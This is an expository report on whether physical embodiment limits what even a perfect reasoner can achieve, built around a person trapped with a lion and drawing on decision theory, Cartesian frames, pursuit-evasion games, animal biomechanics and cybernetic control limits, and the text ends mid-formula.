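# Physical embodiment as a limit on what an agent can achieve, however well it reasons

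## The person and the lion: what is being claimed

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions that affect what happens, such as a person, a lion or a robot. Agents that act on the physical world do so through a physical form, called their embodiment, which limits what they can do and notice. Philosophers, computer scientists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much this restricts an agent that reasons very well. Some expect such an agent to find or build whatever it lacks. Others attribute most of what people achieve to their bodies and tools, and still others think the answer depends on the agent's surroundings.

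In a simple case that illustrates the disagreement, an unarmed person is trapped in a walled yard with a hungry lion that can reach them in about a second. The person may be the best reasoner alive, and may know how lions hunt, predict the path of the lion's leap, and correctly identify what would save them, such as a rifle or ten minutes' warning. The lion still kills them, because nothing their body can do in one second leads to safety.

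Each condition removes a way that reasoning could have helped the person. Being caught leaves them no distance or time. With an hour's notice they could leave, build a barrier or fetch help, and a better reasoner would do these things better. Being unarmed leaves them without tools. A loaded rifle would give them an action that works, at least if they knew how to shoot. The lion's hunger means it won't ignore them. A lion that has just fed may ignore a person who backs off quietly, and then much depends on whether the person works out that they should back off.

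With all its conditions in place, the case supports only the claim that in some situations the best available choice and the worst one end the same way. It does not show that reasoning is useless, or that lions generally defeat people. The description also rules out any escape. If shouting would drive the lion off, the case is a different one, and a clever person might find that way out where a dull one would not. Anyone who applies the case to a real situation therefore has to show that no way out exists, and failing to think of one is some evidence of this but does not establish it.

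### Lions, a cat and a chessboard

In mid-2017, Baumann published *Tool use and intelligence*, a conversation with Lukas Gloor, on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to reduce future suffering. They were discussing the views of the philosopher Magnus Vinding, and their conversation started from the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." Baumann attributed our advantage to weapons and the long cultural process behind them, while Gloor pointed out that a lion could do nothing with a weapon. Vinding replied in July 2017. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, he asked readers to picture "a competent head on a body without legs or arms". Such a head could think of all the equipment it would have liked to have, but it would not escape from lions.

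The sentence about lions and the case of the yard differ in scale, though they are easy to confuse. "We" in the sentence means humanity over many thousands of years, while the case of the yard involves one person for one second. Humans as a species can dominate lions even though this particular person dies, so the two facts are consistent.

Other writers have made much the same point without a lion. In a talk against the fear of runaway artificial intelligence, Maciej Cegłowski gave the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom illness had left almost unable to move, wanting to get a cat into its carrier. In the passage, quoted on the weblog Global Nerdy, Hawking knows a lot about feline behaviour and can model the animal in his mind. He still could not talk it into the carrier, as Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) sums up the example. The Intrinsic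 Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives a chess version, in which a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem, starts with only its king and pawns. The essay argues that an unpractised human with a full set of pieces would beat it easily. It also gives an example from the strategy game Starcraft, in which the machine has to start thirty seconds late.

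The limit in these cases is a little less strict than in the lion case, because Hawking could ask somebody else to lift the cat, and a careless opponent might blunder away the extra pieces. The person in the yard has no helper, and the lion needs no skill to win.

### The terms, on the lion case

Computer scientists usually model an agent and its environment as two parties that take turns. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action from a fixed list (left, right, up and down in one example), and the environment responds. The history is the record of all the turns so far. In the yard, the history is short. The person sees the lion crouch, steps back, sees the lion in the air and raises an arm, and then the interaction ends.

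| Term | Meaning | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
| State | How things stand at a given moment, including the agent's own condition | The lion a few metres off, the person upright, walls all round |
| Action | Something the agent can do at that moment | Stepping back, shouting, raising an arm |
| Action set | Everything the agent can do from where it stands, with the body and tools it has now | All the person's possible movements and sounds; firing a rifle is not among them |
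| Observation | What reaches the agent through its sensors, the channels by which it learns about the state | The sight of the crouch, a growl |
| Policy | A rule that assigns an action to each history of observations | "Keep still while it crouches, jump left when it springs" |
| Outcome | What comes about in the end | The person lives or dies |
| Embodiment | The physical form of the agent, including the parts through which it senses and acts | Two slow legs, no claws, good eyes |
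| Reasoning ability | How well the agent chooses among its actions, given what it has observed | Perfect, if one likes |
| Capability | Being able to bring about a given kind of outcome, which takes reasoning, a suitable body or tools, and an opportunity | The person has no capability to survive |

A policy specifies a response to every turn that events might take. Calling the person's position hopeless means that every policy fails, including those nobody would think of. Better reasoning would not help, because the person would still be choosing from the same set of policies.

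Designers of software agents draw the line between reasoning and embodiment in much the same place. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2014) lists planning, choosing goals and predicting change among an agent's reasoning capabilities, and classes only sensing and actuating (carrying out actions) as physical. In one of its examples, a travel assistant wants to buy a plane ticket from Madrid to Denver online but has no internet connection. As with "shoot the lion", the program can make a good plan that depends on getting a connection, but it cannot buy the ticket until it has one.

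### Having an ability and having the chance to use it

Philosophers distinguish between lacking an ability and having it but lacking the opportunity to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) explains this with two equally trained tennis players, one standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball, the other miles from any court with neither. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first also has the opportunity. The word "can" is used for both ability and opportunity. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, cites the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" sometimes means that a man has the ability, sometimes that he has the opportunity, and sometimes that he has both and could do the thing here and now.

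A champion marksman in the yard has the general ability to shoot a lion but no opportunity to do so, and lacks even the general ability to outrun one. Both lacks are fatal, but they have different remedies. A change of circumstances restores an opportunity, while a missing general ability requires training, a tool or a different body, and no amount of training makes a human run as fast as a lion.

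Knowledge can also outlast the physical capacity to use it. The encyclopedia describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski down a slope but may still know how to ski well enough to teach it. Some philosophers say that the instructor has kept the know-how but lost the ability. Others reply that, although the instructor cannot ski now, the ability also remains in one sense, since the instructor would succeed in suitable circumstances, whether or not those ever arise.

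Kittle also points out that even a general ability holds only in some range of circumstances, which speakers seldom spell out. Someone who says "I can play tennis" means on a regulation court in decent weather, not in a desert sandstorm. "Humans can defeat lions" is likewise true over a range of circumstances that includes having weapons, companions and warning, so "our" advantage does not extend to a person who has none of these.

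### Two meanings of "intelligence"

How much the lion case proves depends on what "intelligence" means. It can mean skill at thinking (learning quickly, drawing sound inferences, foreseeing consequences) or success at reaching goals. Baumann would reserve the word for innate cognitive ability and call success at reaching goals "power", while granting that the two correlate. Vinding, who disagrees with much else in the conversation, insists on the same distinction. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* rejects the picture of intelligence as a brain in a vat making predictions. In the commenter's view, to be intelligent is to "funnel the probability mass of the universe in intended directions", which means making the things one wants more likely to happen.

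Legg and Hutter gave the goal-reaching sense its best-known formal statement. After surveying definitions by psychologists and computer scientists, they settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned it into mathematics in two steps. The first measures how well an agent, written $\pi$, does in a single environment, written $\mu$:

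$$V_{\mu}^{\pi} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward on turn $i$, and $\mathbf{E}$ takes the average over all the ways in which the interaction might go. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which puts every environment on the same scale. The next step adds up the results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

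The sum runs over $E$, the set of all such environments that a computer program could describe. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of an environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) summarizes this as "simpler environments count more". Legg and Hutter defend the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played superb chess and did nothing else, gets a very low score because it collects almost no reward in the other environments. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment.

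The yard can serve as one environment in this sum, with a reward of 1 if the person gets out alive and 0 otherwise. Every policy then gets 0, so the yard adds nothing to any agent's total and cannot distinguish good reasoners from bad ones. Legg and Hutter describe the opposite case, a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so that every policy is optimal, even doing nothing. Their theoretical ideal agent, AIXI, which no real computer could run, has the highest possible score on the measure by definition, but it would also score 0 in the yard.

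If intelligence means reaching goals, the claim about the lion nearly contradicts itself. "However intelligent the person is, they cannot reach their goal" becomes "however successful the person is, they do not succeed". Only the definition's phrase "a wide range of environments" avoids the contradiction, since an agent can do well across the range and fail in one place. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) accordingly classifies the definition as one that treats intelligence as a relationship between agent and environment, rather than as a property of the head alone. If intelligence means thinking well, the claim is substantive. Someone could deny it by holding that a sufficiently good thinker always finds a way, and settling the matter would require looking at what bodies can do. The rest of this report uses this second sense and calls it reasoning ability.

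Legg and Hutter themselves distinguish choosing well from getting good results. In their example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?". Each "Yes" wins the note and each "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "Yes", and on the thirteenth "Yes" the man pulls out a gun and shoots. A player who had not spotted the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter conclude that acting intelligently means taking the action one would expect to work. But the player dies for lack of information, and would say "No" if told about the gun beforehand. Telling the person in the yard everything about the lion would make no difference, because they have no action available that would work.

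A separate, older dispute concerns whether a mind needs a body to be intelligent. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that it does not, provided that something outside the system ties its symbols to consistent meanings. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that thought depends on real interaction with the world. The person in the yard already has a body and thinks very well, so settling this dispute either way would not save them from the lion.

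The lion example raises two other questions. Does an agent's embodiment set a ceiling, meaning an expected result that no policy can beat with the agent's current actions and sensors? If so, can a good enough reasoner always raise that ceiling by getting the missing time, tools, helpers or body before the lion arrives?

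## Why available actions cap what any reasoning can achieve

An agent's embodiment does set a ceiling on its results, and the proof is short enough that all sides can accept it. Let $A$ stand for the agent's action set, and let $\Pi(A)$ be the collection of all policies that use only actions in $A$. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected reward in environment $\mu$, here for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. In the yard it is simply the chance of survival. Then:

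$$V_{\mu}^{\pi} \le V_{\mu}^{*}(A) \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi(A), \qquad \text{where } V_{\mu}^{*}(A) = \sup_{\pi' \in \Pi(A)} V_{\mu}^{\pi'}$$

$V_\mu^*(A)$ is the ceiling. The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that is at least as large as the value of every policy in the collection. If one policy is best, the supremum is that policy's value.

The proof has two lines:

1. However the agent makes up its mind, what it does amounts to following some policy in $\Pi(A)$.
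2. By definition, no policy in $\Pi(A)$ has a value above $V_\mu^*(A)$, so the agent's result can't be higher either.

Reasoning affects which policy an agent follows, but the agent can choose only from the policies that its actions and sensors allow. Sensors matter because a policy can respond only to what the agent observes. Mixing several policies at random cannot beat the best of them, because the agent then scores an average of their values, and an average never exceeds the largest value in it.

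### The lion with numbers

In the strict version of the yard, every policy scores 0. Suppose instead that the lion is a few metres off and may lose interest. The person has three options, with invented chances of survival: 0.05 for running, 0.25 for lying still, and 0.30 for standing up and shouting. Someone who picks at random survives with probability 0.20, the average of the three, while a perfect reasoner picks shouting and survives with probability 0.30.

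If an open door is also within reach, a person who goes for it has a 0.95 chance of getting through and shutting it in time. This raises the ceiling by 0.65, whereas moving from random choice to perfect reasoning without the door gained only 0.10. Even a person who picks at random among the four options now survives with probability 0.39, which is better than the perfect reasoner does without a door.

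The door also makes reasoning more useful. The gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly is 0.10 without the door and 0.56 with it. Someone who panics and runs past the door gets no benefit from it.

For a lone perfect reasoner, adding an action never lowers the best result it can achieve, because it can ignore an option that doesn't help. If the larger action set $A'$ contains everything in $A$, then every policy in $\Pi(A)$ is also in $\Pi(A')$, so the best policy in $\Pi(A')$ is at least as good as the best in $\Pi(A)$.

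### When more options do harm

The word "lone" matters because a rival may respond to the options an agent has. Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a party can gain by giving up its own freedom of action. In a military example with invented payoffs, an army holds a position worth 10 to it, with a bridge behind. If the enemy attacks, the army can fight and end up with 1, or retreat across the bridge and end up with 3. The enemy wants the position but would lose too much in a real battle. While the bridge stands, the enemy expects a retreat, so it attacks and the army gets 3. If the army burns the bridge, it would have to fight if attacked, so the enemy stays away and the army keeps its 10.

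This is consistent with the ceiling result, which compares two action sets in the same environment. Burning the bridge changed the army's environment by changing how the enemy behaved. The army also benefited from having the option to burn the bridge. In the yard, the exception would matter only if the lion behaved differently because of a door the person had not yet used.

More options can also hurt a reasoner who needs time to examine them. Suppose the person can consider three options before the lion arrives and then takes the best of them. If the only options are running, lying still and shouting, they choose shouting and survive with probability 0.30. If we add 27 options that have no chance of success, and the person considers three of the 30 at random, they have a one in ten chance of considering shouting, and their overall chance of survival falls to about 0.06. The ceiling is still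 0.30, but this reasoner usually misses the option that reaches it. A perfect reasoner, who by assumption considers every option without using any time, would still survive with probability 0.30.

### What an agent can ensure, prevent and control

A single survival chance for each action does not show the circumstances in which the action works. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a set of slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of agents, represents those circumstances separately. A Cartesian frame $C$ has three components: the set $A$ of options among which the agent can freely choose, the set $E$ of ways the environment might be, and a rule that gives the outcome $a \cdot e$, in a set $W$ of possible worlds, when the agent takes option $a$ in environment $e$. One can write a small frame as a table, with the agent's options as rows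 and the environments as columns.

Garrabrant then defines three kinds of power. Let $S$ be a property that an outcome may have, such as "the person lives", represented formally as the set of worlds in which it holds.

$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W \mid \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

$$\text{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W \mid \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

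$$\text{Ctrl}(C) = \text{Ensure}(C) \cap \text{Prevent}(C)$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". An agent can ensure a property if some row of the table has it in every column, and can prevent it if some row has it in no column. An agent controls a property if it can do both.

Here is the lion example as a frame. Frames contain no probabilities, so the numbers in the column headings are an addition. They are invented chances of meeting each kind of lion, and they reproduce the survival chances above.

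| | Lame lion (0.05) | Lion that ignores anything lying still (0.25) | Lion that flees from noise (0.30) | Determined lion, some way off (0.35) | Determined lion, very close (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | lives | dies | dies | dies | dies |
| Lie still | dies | lives | dies | dies | dies |
| Stand and shout | dies | dies | lives | dies | dies |
| Go through the door (if there is one) | lives | lives | lives | lives | dies |

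Without the door, no row has "lives" all the way across and none has "dies" all the way across, so the person can neither ensure survival nor prevent it, and it is outside their control. If the outcomes also included the person's posture, the person would control that, because lying still ensures that they are on the ground when the lion arrives and shouting prevents it.

The door raises the best achievable chance of survival from 0.30 to 0.95, but the person still cannot ensure survival, because no option changes the outcome in the last column. One such column is enough to rule it out. In a similar example from Garrabrant, an agent who chooses whether to carry an umbrella controls whether they have it, in rain or sun. He then adds a third environment, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, and the agent no longer controls anything. "Ensure" is therefore a stricter standard than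 most people need in practice, and the door is still valuable to someone facing a lion.

An agent that gains options can still ensure or prevent everything it could before, according to Garrabrant's post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, which supports the earlier point about extra actions. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper on the same theory for philosophers, describes a driver who can take a seaside road, worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or a highway worth 5 in any weather. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. If the three kinds of weather are equally likely and she can't tell which is coming, her ceiling rises from 5 to 6. If she knows it will be sunny, her ceiling stays at 7, because she takes the seaside road anyway. The new road can't make her worse off, even when it doesn't help. The paper also covers commitments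 that remove options, such as burning a bridge, and treats the agent with fewer options as a part, or "subagent", of the agent before the commitment.

A frame represents what an agent could do. It leaves out how well the agent thinks, and Garrabrant sets aside what the agent will or should do. This makes frames convenient for describing the limits an agent's embodiment imposes. But a frame's table lists only the options somebody thought to include. The agent may have a better option that the table omits, such as throwing a jacket over the lion's head, so a limit calculated from an incomplete table can be too low.

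### Strategy inside bodily limits

Mathematicians who study games of pursuit and evasion consider every path that the pursuer and evader could follow. In several of their results, good strategy decides the outcome only within a certain range of speeds.

Robertson's *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games* starts with a woman rowing on a circular lake while a villain waits on the shore. He runs four times as fast as she rows, but she can outrun him on land. If she starts at the centre and rows directly away from him, he catches her, because he can run four lake radii before she lands and needs to cover only half the circumference, about 3.14 radii. She does better to row first in a small circle around the centre, with a radius of, say, 0.23 of the lake's. She can complete this circle faster than he can run around the lake, so eventually she is on the opposite side of the centre from him.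 She then rows the remaining 0.77 radii straight to the shore, while he covers 3.08 radii, just short of the 3.14 he needs to reach her landing point.

She has the same boat and arms under both plans, but only one works. Even that plan would fail if the villain could run more than about 4.14 times as fast as she rows. A cleverer last dash raises that limit a little, but no plan works if he is fast enough.

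The best-known game of this kind resembles the yard even more closely. In the 1930s the mathematician Richard Rado asked whether a lion can catch a man in a circular arena if both have the same top speed. In Robertson's version, the man is a gladiator and the arena has no exits. The game treats both as points, so the lion has to reach the man's exact position. *Lion and Man* (Bollobás, Leader and Walters, 2009) explains that a lion that always runs straight at the man gets arbitrarily close but never reaches him. The lion seems to do better by staying on the line from the centre of the arena to the man. If the man runs along the wall, a lion that starts at the centre and follows this strategy catches him by the time he has run a quarter of the way round.

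For years this passed as the answer. In 1952 the mathematician Abram Besicovitch showed that the man should not run along the wall, and that if he avoids it he can escape forever. The man runs in a series of straight steps:

1. At the start of each step he faces at right angles to the line between himself and the centre, and runs to the side where the lion isn't. Every point on his route is nearer to him than to the lion, so the lion can't catch him during the step.
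2. Each step takes him a little further from the centre. By Pythagoras's theorem, if he starts step $i$ at distance $r_i$ from the centre and runs a distance $t_i$, then $r_{i+1}^2 = r_i^2 + t_i^2$.
3. He makes his steps shrink in proportion to $1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{4}$ and so on. The sum of these numbers grows without limit, so he can go on running forever. The sum of their squares never exceeds about 1.645, so his distance from the centre stays bounded.

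In an arena with a radius of 100 metres, a man who starts 50 metres from the centre and makes his first step 60 metres long stays within about 92 metres of the centre. The people who thought his position was hopeless had considered only the obvious ways of running.

The man cannot escape this way if he and the lion have real bodies. His thousandth step would be 6 centimetres long, and a lion that only has to come within reach of him can do so by running straight at him. Bollobás and colleagues report that the mathematician Hallard Croft proved the lion can also win if there is a limit on how sharply the man can turn. Two lions can catch the man in a circular arena, according to *Escaping an Infinitude of Lions* (2020).

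When several lions chase a man across an endless plain and have the same top speed as him, they can catch him only if he starts out surrounded by them. But *Best Laid Plans of Lions and Men* (2017) shows that a man who is even slightly faster can evade any finite number of lions, as long as he doesn't start at the same point as one of them. So even when both sides play perfectly, a tiny difference in speed can decide whether the man is caught.

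These games also show what a ceiling means when the agent faces an opponent who reasons well. Bollobás and colleagues consider a version in which man and lion take turns moving and stop after a fixed number of moves. In that version there is a distance $\delta$ such that the man can always keep the lion from getting much closer than $\delta$, and the lion can always get to within barely more than $\delta$. Better reasoning cannot keep the man noticeably farther away than $\delta$ unless the lion makes a mistake.

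### When the lion is faster

When a faster pursuer is directly behind someone running straight ahead, the time until capture is the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for the last stage of a chase. If a lion runs at 14 metres per second and the person at 6, a lead of 20 metres lasts 2.5 seconds. If the person runs at 7 metres per second, it lasts about 2.9 seconds. Knowing the formula doesn't give the person more time, but at 6 metres per second they could use it to work out that they can only reach a door less than 15 metres ahead.

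A slower runner may still escape a faster pursuer by turning. Rufus Isaacs, a founder of the mathematical theory of pursuit, introduced a game about this in 1951 (Becker and Garcia, 2018, *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem*). A driver tries to run down a pedestrian in an endless car park. The car is faster but has a minimum turning circle, while the pedestrian can change direction at once. The driver wins by getting within a certain distance of the pedestrian. According to *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020), the definitive work on the game is Antony Merz's doctoral thesis.

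Robertson gives the condition under which the driver can always win. Let $v$ be the pedestrian's speed as a fraction of the car's, and let $c$ be the capture radius as a fraction of the car's turning radius. With $\theta$ standing for the angle whose sine is $v$, the driver is sure to win if

$$c > \theta \sin\theta + \cos\theta - 1$$

For a car with a turning radius of 10 metres, the formula gives these results:

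| Pedestrian's speed, as a share of the car's | Capture radius above which the driver always wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 centimetres |
| 50% | 1.3 metres |
| 90% | 4.4 metres |

Below the threshold, the pedestrian can escape unless the car starts too close. The pedestrian is safest near the centre of the car's turning circle, since the car cannot turn tightly enough to reach it. Above the threshold, a perfect driver catches the pedestrian from any starting position, if necessary by driving away first and then coming back.

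Only the players' speeds, the turning radius and the capture radius, all physical facts, determine which side of the threshold a game falls on. Both players still have to play well. For example, a pedestrian who could have dodged forever will be killed if they run straight ahead.

### Measured lions and zebras

Real animals face the same trade-off between speed and turning. For *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala* (2018), Wilson, Hubel and colleagues fitted wild animals in Botswana with collars that recorded position and acceleration. They recorded 2,726 runs from nine lions and 1,801 from seven zebras, and collected data from five cheetahs and seven impalas. They also measured the power of muscle fibres from the animals' hind legs.

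| | Lion | Zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Speed exceeded in only 2% of the analysed strides (m/s) | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| Highest speed recorded (m/s) | 20.6 | 13.8 |
| Power of the stronger muscle fibres (watts per kilogram) | 108 | 88 |

The lions also accelerated 24% better than the zebras and braked 70% better, but turned only about 10% better, so a zebra comes closest to matching a lion when turning.

The researchers built these measurements into a model of the last two strides of a chase. In each stride an animal can speed up, slow down or turn, within the limits of what its species did in the wild. The places it could reach in two strides form a rough ellipse. The model's chance of capture is the share of the prey's ellipse that the predator's ellipse covers.

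Within those limits, the prey's choice of tactic makes a large difference. A prey animal running flat out cannot speed up, which makes its path easy to predict. It does better to run more slowly and turn. The radius of a turn is the square of the speed divided by the sideways acceleration. With a sideways acceleration of 13 metres per second squared, a zebra running at 5 metres per second turns in a radius of about 1.9 metres, while a lion running at 10 metres per second needs 7.7 metres. *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* reports that cheetahs also slow down to turn, sprinting to close the distance and then slowing 5 to 8 seconds before the end of the hunt so that they can follow the prey's turns.

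These data also suggest that what a body can do depends on more than its top speed. The lions' highest recorded speed was above the impalas' 17.7 metres per second, and the two species' usual fast speeds were nearly identical. The impala's advantage more likely lies in acceleration and turning, at which it did better than the lion in the study. *Big cats in evolutionary arms race with prey*, Inquirer's news report on the study, claims that a healthy impala can always outrun a lion, but the recorded speeds don't support this.

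The model leaves out much of a real hunt, including stealth and surprise. It predicts that a single African wild dog chasing an impala will succeed in 8.2% of hunts, but the observed rate is 15.5%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the dogs catch many impalas opportunistically rather than in one-on-one chases. *Understanding Trophic Interactions in a Warming World* also cautions that body mechanics alone do not determine which animals eat which. The measurements therefore support only the conclusion that, in an open chase, the animals' bodies set the range of possible results and tactics determine where in that range the result falls.

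An unarmed person has a narrow range of options. The person is slower than a zebra, and although a well-timed sidestep might make the lion miss, the lion will attack again. If each sidestep worked 70% of the time, an invented and generous figure, the person would have about a 17% chance of surviving five attacks. A zebra that dodges well may gain enough ground to escape, but the walls of the yard trap the person.

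### Whether the result is trivial

One might object that this ceiling is obvious. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) make a related complaint about researchers who expect robots to gain a special kind of intelligence from moving around in the world. They write that different actions having different effects is a generic fact about technology, not a special contribution of bodies. Someone could likewise say that no one needs a formula to see that a person with a door can do things that a person without one can't.

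The proof is indeed trivial. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses that very word as its entire proof that extra options never reduce what an agent can ensure. Stating the result precisely is still useful, because it divides a failure into two amounts:

$$1 - V_{\mu}^{\pi} = \bigl(1 - V_{\mu}^{*}(A)\bigr) + \bigl(V_{\mu}^{*}(A) - V_{\mu}^{\pi}\bigr)$$

The left side is how far the agent falls short of certain success. The first bracket on the right is the loss that no policy could have avoided, and the second is the loss from choosing badly. Without a door, a person who picks at random falls short by 0.80, of which 0.70 was unavoidable and 0.10 came from poor choice. With the door, the same person falls short by 0.61, of which 0.05 was unavoidable and 0.56 came from poor choice. The person reasons equally badly in both cases, but better reasoning would have helped much more with the door.

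The precise statement also helps us judge claims that a position is hopeless. One working policy is enough to refute such a claim, as Besicovitch's did for the man in the arena. Supporting it requires an argument that covers every policy, such as Robertson's condition for the driver.

The result does not establish how high the ceiling is. For a person with one second to act against a lion, it may be close to zero. Given an hour, the person could walk out through a gate and come back with a rifle. Their body can already perform each of those actions, so the ceiling for the whole hour includes whatever the rifle makes possible. Someone who expects a good reasoner to overcome almost any obstacle can therefore accept the result and still hold that an agent with enough time nearly always has a very high ceiling.

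## Why sensors cap it too, and how a body's reach is measured

The ceiling depends on what an agent can observe as well as what it can do. Suppose the lion is equally likely to be nervous or bold, and the survival chances of 0.30 for shouting and 0.25 for lying still are averages over the two moods. The separate figures for each mood are also invented.

| | Nervous lion | Bold lion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
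| Shout | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Lie still | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

A person who cannot tell the moods apart has to do the same thing in both, so their best option is to shout, which gives them a 0.30 probability of surviving. A person who can tell them apart shouts at a nervous lion and lies still for a bold one, and survives with probability 0.50 (half of 0.6 plus half of 0.4). Both people have the same body and reason perfectly. The first person cannot make up the difference of 0.20 by thinking harder, because nothing they observe depends on the lion's mood.

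That last condition is easy to get wrong. If nervous lions twitch their tails, the person's eyes already pick up the information, and the ceiling was 0.50 all along. Someone who didn't know what the twitch meant would fall short because of poor knowledge or reasoning, and a better reasoner might work it out. If there is time, the person might also stamp a foot and watch how the lion reacts.

Suppose the person can only guess the mood, and guesses right with probability $q$ whichever mood it is. Acting on the guess then gives a survival chance of $0.05 + 0.45q$. This is 0.41 at 80% accuracy, but at 55% it is slightly less than the 0.30 from always shouting, so a perfect reasoner would ignore the guess and shout.

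### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He treated survival as regulation, which means keeping some condition within limits despite disturbances. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he considers a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse can change posture, get warmer or cooler, or lose an ear and still count as having survived. Whatever the cat does, the mouse has to stay within the set of states that count as survival.

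Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how far an agent can narrow the range of outcomes. "Variety" here means the number of distinguishable possibilities, or the base-2 logarithm of that number when measured in bits.

Suppose a dial has nine positions in a circle. A disturbance can leave the pointer at any of them, and the agent wants it to end up in the same place every time. The agent can see the pointer perfectly but has only three responses: leaving it alone, turning it three places, or turning it six.

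| Where the disturbance leaves the pointer | Leave it | Turn it three places | Turn it six places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | **2** | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | **3** | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | **1** |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | **2** |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | **3** |
| 7 | 7 | **1** | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | **2** | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | **3** | 6 |

The choices in bold bring the pointer to position 1, 2 or 3, and no policy can reduce the number of possible positions below three. With nine disturbances and three responses, the agent must use at least one response for three or more disturbances, and the same response to different disturbances always leaves the pointer in different positions. The uncontrolled variety is therefore at least $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

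Poor sensors have the same effect as too few responses. Suppose the agent can turn the dial by any number of places but sees only whether the pointer is among positions 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. It can then respond to only three different observations, so at least three outcomes remain possible. To bring the pointer to one place every time, the agent needs nine responses and the ability to tell the nine positions apart.

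The general statement, as Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it, is

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

where $V(D)$ is the variety of the disturbances in bits, $V(R)$ that of the responses and $V(E)$ that of the outcomes. $K$ is the variety that the surroundings absorb without any response from the agent, called buffering. The dial has no buffering, so the bound is $3.17 - 1.58 - 0$, or about 1.58 bits.

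On their Principia Cybernetica page, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn reject the often-quoted version of the law that omits $K$ and claims a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. It copes with a complicated environment because its blind movements usually carry it somewhere favourable.

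The door in the lion example works because the law's condition does not hold there. A shut door stops the lion whether it is nervous or bold and whether it leaps left or right, so one response gives the same outcome against many disturbances. A weapon or a fire might do something similar, which means an agent does not always need a separate response for every threat.

The law also concerns only the number of possible outcomes, not whether they are good. If the person dies whatever the lion does, the outcome never varies, so regulation is perfect by this measure. The mouse needs outcomes in which it stays alive, and having few possible outcomes does not guarantee that.

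### What a bit of information can buy

In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) related his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much error a correction channel can remove. A channel is anything that carries information, such as a nerve or a telegraph line, and its capacity is the most information it can carry in a given time. In an example from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, reporting an insect's movements around a pond takes about 2.53 bits a minute. Someone who can send or withhold a puff of smoke every 15 seconds can transmit 4 bits a minute, which is enough. If the smoke could carry only 2 bits a minute, no code could get the full report through.

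In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a limit of this kind for control. They compare an agent that acts without observing the state with one that observes it first. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the result, calls them blind and sighted policies.

They measure disorder by Shannon's entropy. If the state $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

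$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A state known for certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Let $C$ be the agent's action and $X'$ the state afterwards. The mutual information $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the starting state. It is zero for a blind agent. The limit is

$$H(X) - H(X') \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

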